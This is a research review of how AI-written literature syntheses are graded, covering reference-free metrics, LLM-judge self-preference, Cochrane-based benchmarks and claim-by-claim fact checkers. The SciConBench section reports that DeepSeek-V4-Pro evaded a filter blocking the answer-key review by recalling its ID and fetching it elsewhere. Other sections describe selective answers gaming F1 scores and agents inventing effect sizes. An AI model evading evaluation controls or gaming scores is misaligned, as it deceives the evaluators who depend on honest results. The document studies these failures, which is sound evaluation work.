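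The systems in the competition were also small and made many mistakes. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025) tested whether sorting studies' claims by topic before summarising them helps, using the stronger models GPT-4 and Claude 3 and the smaller Mistral-7B on 30 Cochrane topics. Four experts compared pairs of summaries, including the human-written Cochrane abstracts. Those abstracts won 20% of their comparisons, while Claude 3's summaries of unsorted claims won 81%. The human abstracts had the highest win rate for relevance to the topic (58%) and the lowest for clarity (9%).

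Two other experts rated coverage and factuality against the abstracts of the original studies. When Mistral-7B received claims that a language model had sorted, its coverage score fell from 3.86 to 3.25 on a five-point scale and its factuality score from 3.18 to 2.62. Its win rate still rose slightly, from 36% to 39%. Hsu and colleagues conclude that coverage and factuality may not be the main drivers of expert preference.

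The experts may care more about clear writing once the content is good enough. Or they may not have noticed the errors, since they were choosing between two summaries while other people checked the summaries against the studies. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who validates a grader by whether it predicts which summary experts prefer, because a grader could pass that test by rewarding readable prose.

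In this study, the entailment metrics also correlated only weakly with the experts' factuality ratings, while ROUGE and BERTScore reached correlations of 0.59 and 0.56. The program compared summaries with the source material rather than with a human-written conclusion, which may explain why ROUGE did so much better here than in the competition. The experts rated only 27 topics for factuality, so the ordering of the metrics could easily change.

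### Matching facts instead of wording

More recent tests take a published text, draw a list of facts from it and use a language model to look for each fact in the answer. *DeepSynth-Eval* does this with checklists of about 200 items per survey. The method fixes both faults of ROUGE. A reworded fact still counts, and an answer that says magnesium does not work loses a mark if the item says it does. Anyone who doubts a score can check which items the answer missed.

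Zhang and colleagues checked their judge model by grading each original survey against its own checklist. The surveys averaged 96.1%, so the judge detects nearly all the items when they are present. The AI systems, which were 2025 models, scored at most 35.5% on the full test, even though they received the papers that the survey cited. When GPT-5.2 wrote its report in one pass, it got 26% of the items right and 4% wrong, and left out 70%.

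Some of those omissions are surely failures, but others may be reasonable choices. The systems received a request based on the survey's title and abstract, while the checklist came from the survey's full text. The prescribed structure and the threshold for full marks partly allow for this, but the items still come from what one team of authors thought worth including. The 96.1% measures how well a survey matches a list made from itself, and a second good survey of the same topic might score much lower.

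*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter kind of text, the related-work section of a research paper, which describes earlier work. The researchers gave AI systems the abstracts of 63 recent computer science papers and asked them to find sources and write the section. A language model extracted the essential facts from each original section, and the content score was the share of these facts that the new section contained. Another score was the share of the original's important references that the system cited.

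The best existing product, OpenAI's deep-research system, included 39% of the facts and 19% of the important references. When Patel and colleagues gave their own system the important references so that it did not need to search, its share of the facts rose from 31% to 53%. Poor searching therefore explains part of the gap. The other 47% could be facts that the system should have reported or facts that another expert would also have left out, and the score treats the two alike.

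The original human-written section gets 100% for facts and references by construction. But when a judge model compared each new section directly with the original on organisation, the deep-research system won 86% of the time.

Deciding which references are important is also a matter of judgment. Patel and colleagues describe the original reference list as only one reasonable set. They used a language model to pick out the references that an author could not omit or replace. Its choices matched those of computer science PhD students on 66% of references (kappa of about 0.32), and it marked only about half of the references that the students considered important. The students also judged the extracted facts and found all of them relevant. This supports including those facts, but it does not show whether the original authors left out an essential one.

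The paired meta-analyses that Useem and colleagues studied give a rough idea of how human experts would do on such a test. In the pairs that could be compared, the Cochrane teams included 240 trials, and the other teams included 129 of those. If the Cochrane lists were the answer key, the other teams, who were experienced reviewers answering the same questions, would have scored 54%.

Framing causes more trouble than selection when researchers disagree. Authors write a related-work section to explain why their own paper is needed, and this affects how they describe earlier work. Survey authors can also take a side. If they trust the fixed-effect analysis of the magnesium trials, a checklist item based on their survey might read "magnesium does not reduce mortality". A report that explains both analyses and tentatively concludes that some patients benefit could then lose a mark, even though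 it describes the evidence more fully than the survey. The same report would gain the mark if the checklist came from a survey on the other side.

### Grading without a reference

A reference-free metric scores a text without comparing it with a human-written version. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) explain in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that researchers developed such metrics because references are expensive and, for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, hard to write. These metrics have another advantage when the research is disputed, because nobody has to choose whose review to use as the reference.

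One approach is to use a model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and Prism-src, a metric for translation, averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | source text, earlier words)

where n is the number of words or word pieces in the translation. A score closer to zero means that the model finds the text more probable. Another approach is to compare the text with its sources. QuestEval, a metric for summaries, generates questions and answers from both the source and the summary, and measures how many of them the other text answers correctly. A third metric, COMET-QE, learns from human quality ratings to predict a score from the source and the translation. Today developers often use an LLM judge with no reference text.

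Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that all reference-free metrics amount to using one text generator to grade another. A generator can be described as a function that scores a candidate text given its source, together with a search for the highest-scoring candidate. A reference-free metric is also such a function, so anyone can turn it into a generator by searching for the text it scores highest. That text gets the best possible score, whether or not it is any good. A reference-based metric also needs a human-written reference text, which a generator does not have when it writes.

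A clear example is a German sentence about a man who is not ill but has a bad *Kater*, which can mean a hangover or a tomcat. The human translation, which used "hangover", scored −1.6 on Prism-src. A translation that said he had "one powerful cat" scored higher, at −0.4, because the model behind the metric assigned it a higher probability.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on translation and news summaries. They had a translation system generate several candidates and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. For German to English, this raised the score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competition entry. But the texts they optimised for the three metrics were often average or worse by reference-based scores. Prism-src also scored almost every German-to-English system above the human translations.

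They then took the texts that each metric scored highest and used them as references for BERTScore. The resulting scores for translation systems had an average correlation of 0.95 with those from Prism-src and 0.92 with those from COMET-QE. Grading with these metrics is therefore close to comparing each answer with a reference that the metric's own model wrote. If such a metric were used to grade a literature synthesis, the hidden reference would be the model's own reading of the studies. A published survey used as the reference can also be one-sided, but critics can read it and object.

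The argument has weak points. Deutsch and colleagues mostly judged quality with reference-based scores, because new human ratings would have cost too much. They also discuss an earlier study of Prism-src that found no sign of similar systems ranking too high. The formal step does not show that grading without a reference is worthless, because an expert who grades a review after reading only the studies also turns a source and a text into a score, and that expert's grade can still have value. The value of a grade depends on whether the grader can recognise an answer better than the one it would have written. COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, showed less bias against human translations than the other two metrics.

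### What still holds for 2026 models

The objection that reference-free metrics undervalue human writing is weaker now, because human writing is no longer reliably better than AI writing. A metric that scores an AI translation above the human one may be right. Kim and colleagues looked at expert ratings from an annual translation competition. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but the best AI system beat it in all three pairs in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error.

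The claim that models favour text like their own has held up better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to a question without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the difference is +2.

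The difference was positive for all eight models and averaged 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names reduced it slightly, so the models were probably responding to something in the answers themselves. This could be style or a shared idea of what a good answer contains. A model that interprets a disputed literature in a particular way will tend to give that interpretation in its own answer and rate other answers higher when they share it. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so the study cannot show whether the model that wrote an answer or the other seven ranked it more accurately.

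*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests that self-preference effects may be smaller than they appear. It reproduced four well-known studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judges' uncertainty. It also notes that early studies could count a model as biased when it correctly preferred its own better answer. Ansari and colleagues avoid that mistake because every judge ranks the same answer, but uncertainty between similar answers may still explain part of their result.

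The problem extends beyond a model's own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour other models that make similar mistakes, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Using a judge from a different company therefore helps less than one might hope. The judge can also be given a human reference, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that the judge's own knowledge can still cause failures.

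Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free scores to diagnose problems, not as a target to maximise. That still makes sense because a developer who trains a system to please one judge may teach it that judge's views. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting a reference-free score next to a reference-based one so that readers can see where the two differ. In their tests, the gap between the scores worked well for detecting references with untranslated passages or the wrong sentence. With one of the strongest metrics, however, it did no better than chance at detecting references with a wrong name in an otherwise sound sentence.

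## Using the conclusions of systematic reviews as an answer key

Systematic reviews appeal to people who build benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) because they report their question, the studies they included and their conclusion. A benchmark can give a system the same question and compare the system's work with the reviewers' at most stages. Cochrane reviews are especially convenient because they state their objectives and conclusions in separate sections, so a program can turn thousands of them into questions with answers.

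The record of a systematic review is a more reliable answer key for some stages of the review than for others. Anyone can look up how many patients died in each group of a trial, but trained reviewers often disagree in their judgments of whether the trial was at high risk of bias and how far to trust its result.

### Accuracy at each stage

In the search stage, a correct result is a study that the reviewers included. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 422 meta-analyses in Nature Portfolio journals. About 50 annotators recorded each meta-analysis's question, eligibility rules, included studies and conclusion. The researchers mixed the included articles they could find in PubMed, the main public index of medical research, with similar articles that did not qualify, to make a pool of 140,585. They tested AI systems on 86 of the meta-analyses. On average, the best search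 program placed 91.7% of the articles the reviewers had included among its first 200 results.

Some of the program's apparent mistakes came from the answer key, because the reviewers could not have seen articles published after the year they stopped searching. When Xie and colleagues removed these articles, the share of the top 20 results that matched the reviewers' list rose from 34% to 44%.

In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested screening by running a workflow called otto-SR on 32,357 citations from five reviews. It accepted 96.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included and rejected 97.9% of the rest. Graduate-level researchers working in pairs accepted 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports that, on a sample of 800 abstracts, the best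 of the 2024 models tested caught every eligible one, while the best human caught 77.5%. The answer key for otto-SR was one team's decisions, so some of the pairs' misses may have been reasonable disagreements.

The systems in *MetaSyn* did much worse, and none listed more than 51.2% of the reviewers' articles in its final report. The design of the test partly explains this, because most of the systems wrote a report from a batch of titles and abstracts and got credit only for the articles listed in it. Even when GPT-5.4 received only the correct articles, its reports listed just 48% of them. The score therefore doesn't distinguish articles that the model judged ineligible from articles that it merely left out. But a system that screened each article separately also kept only 49% of the correct articles it had found, so omissions from reports do not explain the whole gap with otto-SR.

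Data extraction has the most reliable answer key because the correct figure is usually in the trial's report. Otto-SR extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers. Adjudicators had first checked the original reviewers' figures without knowing where each one came from, so the key did not simply repeat the reviewers' errors.

Pooling is arithmetic once someone has chosen the data and the statistical model. Choosing the model takes judgment, as the two odds ratios for magnesium showed. *MetaSyn* does not score extraction or pooling, but Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, replacing an estimated 12 work-years of human effort. After two people had checked the screening and extraction, an effect became statistically significant in two of the reviews and stopped being significant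 in a third review.

The last stage is the conclusion, which *MetaSyn* classifies as positive, negative or mixed. The AI systems matched the reviewers' category in 51% to 62% of cases. Finding more of the reviewers' studies did not clearly help. With a better search program, DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed 51% of the correct articles instead of 45%, but its conclusions matched in only 51% of cases instead of 59%. That drop amounts to seven meta-analyses and may be chance. The categories are also coarse, because "mixed" covers both a finding of no effect and a finding that the studies conflict, which are very different answers to a disputed question.

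### Risk-of-bias ratings

Published reviews are hardest to use as an answer key for judging risk of bias. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) compared four models from early 2025 with published human ratings. They used 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated with the original seven-item tool, and 100 that meta-analyses in leading medical journals had rated with its successor, RoB 2. RoB 2 has five areas and an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Each model also rated the trials a second time to test its consistency. The table gives kappa for each comparison.

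| Model | Original tool: model and humans | Original tool: same model twice | RoB 2: model and humans | RoB 2: same model twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Most models found at least some concerns in many trials that the human reviewers had rated low risk. On RoB 2, their agreement with the published ratings was barely better than chance. But Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained human reviewers typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on this tool, so we can't expect a model to agree with one team of reviewers much better than another team would.

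Sahu (2026) makes this objection to an earlier study that used Cochrane's ratings as the reference, in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* tested the reference directly. Three experienced reviewers used RoB 2 to rate 46 trials from Cochrane reviews and settled their differences, but their agreed ratings still differed significantly from Cochrane's. The researchers then compared the models' ratings with both sets.

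Models assess risk of bias more accurately when the tool requires less interpretation. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) notes that models have exceeded 85% accuracy on a modified version of the original tool that relies on finding explicit statements in the text, but have done worse on RoB 2.

Cao and colleagues report a far better result for otto-SR, an agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2, measured with Gwet's AC2. This coefficient corrects for chance differently from kappa and tends to be higher when most ratings fall into one category. The choice of coefficient explains only part of the gap, since the four models tested by Nyrhi and colleagues reached just 0.17 to 0.45 on AC2. The two studies also tested different systems and used different answer keys. Cao and colleagues had adjudicators revise the original ratings before using them as the key. Adjudication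 removes careless errors, but it can also make the key reflect one group's interpretation of the tool. Similarly, the students trained by da Costa and colleagues agreed almost perfectly with each other because they had learned the same interpretation.

### Drawing a conclusion from the same studies

A system can reach a different conclusion from a review because it found different studies or because it interpreted the same studies differently. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, isolated the second cause by giving models the studies behind each conclusion. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, the model compares an outcome under two treatments and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. A program marks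 the answer correct if it matches the review's.

The benchmark includes a question only if the studies that report usable numbers carry at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. The models may still have had less to read than the reviewers, since full text was available for only 114 of the 329 articles and the rest were abstracts.

Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews' conclusions on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models did best when the reviewers' answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", when they tended to give a definite answer instead. Telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not fix this.

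Accuracy was also lower when studies conflicted. The researchers had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time and counted how many of these answers matched the review. Given the full set of studies, the model was right 92% of the time when all of its single-study answers matched and 41% of the time when none did. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the same model produced both sets of answers and may have misread a study the same way twice. Polzak and colleagues also take the gap as a sign that models struggle to combine conflicting studies.

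One question is whether more patients survive to leave hospital when untrained bystanders give continuous chest compressions than when they pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, and a model answered "no difference". The reviewers pooled the trials and found 21% better survival with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). The model's reasoning is wrong because trials that are each too small to show an effect can show one when pooled.

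The answer key is easier to dispute for a question about people with HIV and cryptococcal infection. The question is whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a harmful inflammatory reaction as the immune system recovers. One of the two trials found a significantly higher risk, and the other found no significant difference. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers chose "uncertain effect" because there were few cases and the staff diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment patients had received. The reviewers' caution is sensible, but another team could judge the same weaknesses less serious and conclude that the risk is probably higher, and the benchmark would mark that team wrong too.

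Clinicians also answered the questions, under a time limit, and the best result was below 75%, though more time would probably have raised it. The best model's score was still closer to the best clinicians' score than theirs was to 100%. So a model's 37% miss rate should not be read as the rate at which it makes mistakes a competent doctor would avoid.

### Drawing a conclusion from an open search

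In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to what people ask of AI systems. In their benchmark, SciConBench, an AI agent gets a question and search tools and must write a paragraph-long conclusion. By October 2026 the benchmark had 9,214 questions. A language model wrote each one from the objectives of a Cochrane review.

The scoring program splits the agent's conclusion and the review authors' conclusions into single facts. It then computes

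precision = s × (1 − c)

where s is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports and c is the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the facts in the authors' conclusions that the agent's answer covers. The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose an answer contains 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts three, and it covers four of the authors' ten facts. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, recall is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.42.

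An agent with web access could look up the review. Jung and colleagues prevent this with what they call a clean room, a filter between the agent and its tools. The filter removes search results that come from Cochrane's database, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or appeared after the review. It also blocks web pages that contain "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a check of 150 tool outputs, the filter removed every copy of the target reviews, though some indirect leaks, such as news coverage, got through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by recalling a review's identification number from its training and using it to fetch the article from a different database. The researchers then blocked this method.

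The table shows F1 scores on 268 reviews published after January 2025. The deep-research systems always search, so they have no score without it.

| System | No search | Open search | Search with the review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
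| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Blocking the review lowered every system's score, which suggests that open search helped largely by leading agents to the answer. With the review blocked, the models that were also tested without search scored about the same as or worse than they did from memory, so access to the original trials barely brought their answers closer to Cochrane's. The models may be poor at combining trials, or the trials may not reveal which outcomes a particular review team will choose to report.

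One newer model does somewhat better. SciConBench has a public dashboard, updated monthly with newly published reviews and results for new models. In the September 2026 release, GPT-6.1 Sol scored an F1 of 0.411 with the reviews blocked. Six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The 185 reviews in this release only partly overlap with the original sample, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is a rough measure of progress.

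A perfect score is not a realistic comparison for any of these figures. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, those conclusions scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring program deducts little from answers that match the key, but not what a second team of experts would score working independently. Jung and colleagues have no human baseline for that, since a Cochrane review can take more than two years to produce. The Cochrane and non-Cochrane teams that Useem and colleagues compared often pooled different trials, so a second team could fall well short of 0.95.

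### What a mismatch means

An answer can differ from a review because the system made an error, because it read the evidence in another defensible way, or because the review is out of date. Jung and colleagues examined 30 answers by hand, and their examples show how hard it can be to tell which of these reasons explains a difference.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote in one answer that high-quality evidence shows the DASH diet, designed to lower blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, because the trials were small and short and many had a high risk of bias. Gemini's claim looks like a plain error, because short trials with few patients cannot provide high-quality evidence about rare events, no matter which team rates them.

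Another answer, from o3-deep-research, concerned surgery for bleeding in the brain. It said that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery from early open surgery. The review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues say the answer got the direction of the effect wrong, but both statements could be true. The answer is about early open surgery, while the review's conclusion is tentative and covers clot removal in general. A doctor who gives most weight to the largest trials could defend the answer, just as some of the magnesium readers trusted the huge trial over the pooled result. The answer is still incomplete if it omits the possible benefit.

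A review can also miss trials published between its search and its own publication. A Cochrane review of therapy for insomnia in people with cancer was published in October 2025 but was based on a search from April. The clean room blocks search results that appeared after the review was published, but not those from the six months before. An agent that used a good trial from that summer could lose marks even though it had better evidence than the reviewers.

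Contradictions are also a small share of the total. When o3-deep-research was blocked from accessing the review, the review supported 45% of the facts in its answers, contradicted 6% and did neither for 49%. Facts in the last group lower precision, although some may be true but not covered by the review. Still, 73% of the system's answers contained at least one contradiction.

The most secure evidence of error is independent of the review. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs and found failures of synthesis in 18. Some agents reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. Others claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain". A checker can confirm the first kind of error from the log alone, and it would still be an error if the review were wrong.

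To sort the remaining mismatches, experts would have to read the evidence and decide whether the system or the review had the better case. The scores of MedEvidence, *MetaSyn* and SciConBench don't include such judgments. For SciConBench, two doctors labeled whether facts matched the review, not whether the review was right, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. Even on that narrower question, the first two doctors gave the same label to only 69% of the facts in the precision test. Polzak and colleagues suggest that future work could use a consensus of several experts to make the answer key more reliable.

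Cao and colleagues came closest, because two people checked every discrepancy between otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews. Otto-SR had found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. If the original lists had served as the key, at least 50 of the 114 would have counted as errors, for a precision of at most 56%. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews, because otto-SR was also updating the reviews. Either way, the check showed that apparent errors were improvements. However, it covered the choice of studies and the extracted data, where it is easier to establish who is right than for a conclusion.

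A simple calculation shows why this matters more as AI systems improve. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, one of them right, that the reviews are right 90% of the time, and that the systems' errors are unrelated to the reviews' errors. A system that is right 80% of the time will disagree with the reviews on 26% of questions:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The system is right in 31% of its disagreements with the key. If its accuracy rises to 95%, it disagrees with the key on only 14% of questions, but it is right in 68% of those disagreements. A benchmark without adjudication would mark the system wrong in every disagreement. A disputed question may have no single right answer, in which case even this calculation is too favorable to the key.

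Jung and colleagues defend the use of Cochrane reviews, though they accept that the reviews rely on human judgment and may carry biases, such as an emphasis on Western clinical research. They point to Cochrane's reputation, its advice to check for new evidence about every two years and its practice of withdrawing reviews that are badly out of date. They also cite an earlier study in which only a small share of reviews changed their conclusions when updated. The benchmark tests models on recent reviews, which further limits the problem of outdated conclusions.

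A conclusion's stability across updates addresses the worry about dates well but the worry about interpretation less well. A review can keep the same conclusion through several updates because the same team, or its successors, keeps making the same judgments, so stability does not show that an independent team would agree.

The better argument for Cochrane is that no cheaper source offers thousands of expert conclusions reached under a protocol, with so much of the reasoning recorded. Errors in the answer key also don't necessarily change how systems rank. In the calculation above, the more accurate system still matches the reviews more often, 86% of the time compared with 74%. The ranking becomes unreliable if some systems share Cochrane's habits more than others do. For example, a developer could raise a system's score by training it on Cochrane reviews until it picked the same outcomes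 and expressed uncertainty in the same places, even if it weighed the trials no better than before.

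## Checking a long answer claim by claim

SciConBench scores an answer by splitting it into individual facts and looking for each one in a Cochrane review. A program can also look for each fact in Wikipedia, on the web or in the research literature, so nobody has to choose one review as the answer key. The method suits long reports because the program checks every claim in the same way, however many there are.

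### From a text to a score

Suppose a report contains the sentence "Lee's 2015 trial enrolled 300 patients, and it found that the drug shortened hospital stays." A language model splits it into atomic claims, which are single statements that a checker can verify separately. The claim "it found that the drug shortened hospital stays" does not identify the trial or the drug, so the model adds both names. A program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a language model reads the results and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The program combines the labels into a score.

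*NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, keeps a claim split from a longer text only if it makes sense alone, is specific enough to verify, makes one assertion and preserves the original meaning. Models can usually split simple text into claims like these. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 claims with the 15 encyclopedia-style answers they were split from. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed more context, and three claims in the answers had been left out.

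The simplest way to combine the labels dates from 2023, when Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored biographies written by language models:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

Freelancers checked the biographies against Wikipedia for about $4 each, and ChatGPT scored 58%. An automated version then scored 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

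The score rests on three assumptions: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions, and warned that the score does not apply to debatable facts or to sources that often conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions.

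FActScore measures only precision, so a system can raise its score by writing less. In 2024, the researchers behind LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, added a measure of recall. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted this formula and set K to the median number of claims in the answers under comparison.

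### How a selective answer wins

Suppose eight of a drug's 20 trials found a benefit. Answer A correctly reports only those eight. Answer B reports all 20 but gets one wrong. Each reported result counts as one claim.

| | Supported claims | Precision | F1 with K = 8 | F1 with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.571 |
| Answer B | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.950 |

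Answer A scores higher than B on precision, and also on F1 when K is 8, although a reader of A would think that every trial had succeeded. Raising K even to 9 reverses the F1 ranking, as A drops to 0.941 and B stays at 0.974. But any supported claim counts toward K, including true details about the favourable trials, such as where each one took place. Adding 12 of these to A would give it 20 supported claims out of 20 and an F1 of 1.0 even when K is 20.

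K also depends on which other systems are compared. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that changing which systems were included could move F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. If most systems report only the favourable trials, the median falls and the selective answer gets full recall.

An answer can also mislead by omission even when the facts are not in dispute. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that correctly says she was removed from the line of succession but doesn't explain how she returned to it and became queen.

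A wider search can catch some omissions. The usual checker searches for evidence on each claim in the answer, so it never looks for the 12 missing trials. If it also searched for trials of the drug in general, it would find them and could mark the answer down. An answer covering 20 trials clearly should mention the unfavourable ones, but any answer covering 2,000 papers will omit most of them, and someone has to decide which omissions matter.

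### How often the checkers are wrong

Later checkers differ mainly in how they search. SAFE, which came with LongFact, makes up to five Google searches for each claim. VeriScore skips opinions and other unverifiable statements, and searches once for each remaining claim. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, and 100 seconds, to check a 14-sentence answer. VeriFastScore speeds this up with a model trained to extract and verify claims together. FIRE keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. EAVer groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure, and reuses the evidence it finds.

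*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 6,954 human-labelled claims from answers to general questions. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them, along with its own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on 621 claims from AI-written research reports. The table's first two columns of figures come from *EAVer* and the last from *DeepFact*.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted, general answers | Accuracy, research reports |
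|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | – |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 55.9% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 52.5% |
| FIRE | 38 | 48% | 58.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | – |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% | – |
| DeepFact-Eval | – | – | 83.4% |

Even the best checkers in the general test accepted about 36% of the unsupported claims. The five older checkers ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, which may account for some of their errors. Claude Opus 4.8, working without search, accepted 42% and did better overall than those five. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulty with a checker that keeps sentences whole. Its accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims so that guessing scores 50%, ranged from 64.8% to 70.4% depending on the model.

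Research reports were harder still for the older checkers. About 59% of the claims in the test by Huang and colleagues were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have matched or beaten SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE. These three read only short excerpts from search results, while the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper. When the excerpts are inconclusive, such checkers tend to label the claim unsupported. VeriScore, for instance, accepted only 37% of the supported claims. The same problem occurs with simpler facts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE rejected the statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it, but the search excerpts did not include them.

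DeepFact-Eval summarises whole documents and then runs follow-up queries about the details that matter for the claim. Its accuracy rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because the experts who produced the labels revised them after reading its arguments.

The experts, who had PhD-level training, did poorly before they saw the AI checkers' arguments. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers among those the experts reviewed, and 120 of the 143 contained deliberate errors. The experts judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, which means they accepted at least 33 of the false claims. Marking every claim wrong would have scored 84%. After three rounds of reviewing the checkers' arguments, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. They weren't simply deferring to the checkers, because experts who had been right usually kept their answer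 when the checker was wrong.

A score also depends on which source the checker uses. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies with a web search and then against each person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web search had supported, and the ranking of the systems changed. The other claims may still be true, since an article leaves out many true facts. In a separate test, two people checked 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. An "unsupported" label is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false.

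### Checking the citations

A research report usually names its sources, so a checker can read those instead of searching. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 tests of such reports, and most of them measure citation recall, citation precision or both. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they are attached to. If a report makes ten claims and its citations fully support seven of them, recall is 0.7. If 12 of its 16 citations help to support their claims, precision is 0.75.

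Claim checking works best on errors that can be checked directly against a source. If a report cites a paper that does not exist, a database search will usually reveal it. If it gives a trial's death rate as 12% and the paper has 21%, a checker can compare the two without understanding the wider debate. Such errors were once very common. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenScholar* that GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations when asked for recent literature. Their own system, which retrieved papers before writing, cited as accurately as human experts. As systems improved, the typical fault changed. Hwang and colleagues found that research systems strayed off-topic more often than they made things up. The test they examined therefore also measures the share of paragraphs that address the question.

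Automated checking also costs far less than expert reading. An expert can spend hours on one difficult claim, while DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts the cost of that report to about $42 but lowers accuracy from 83% to 76%.

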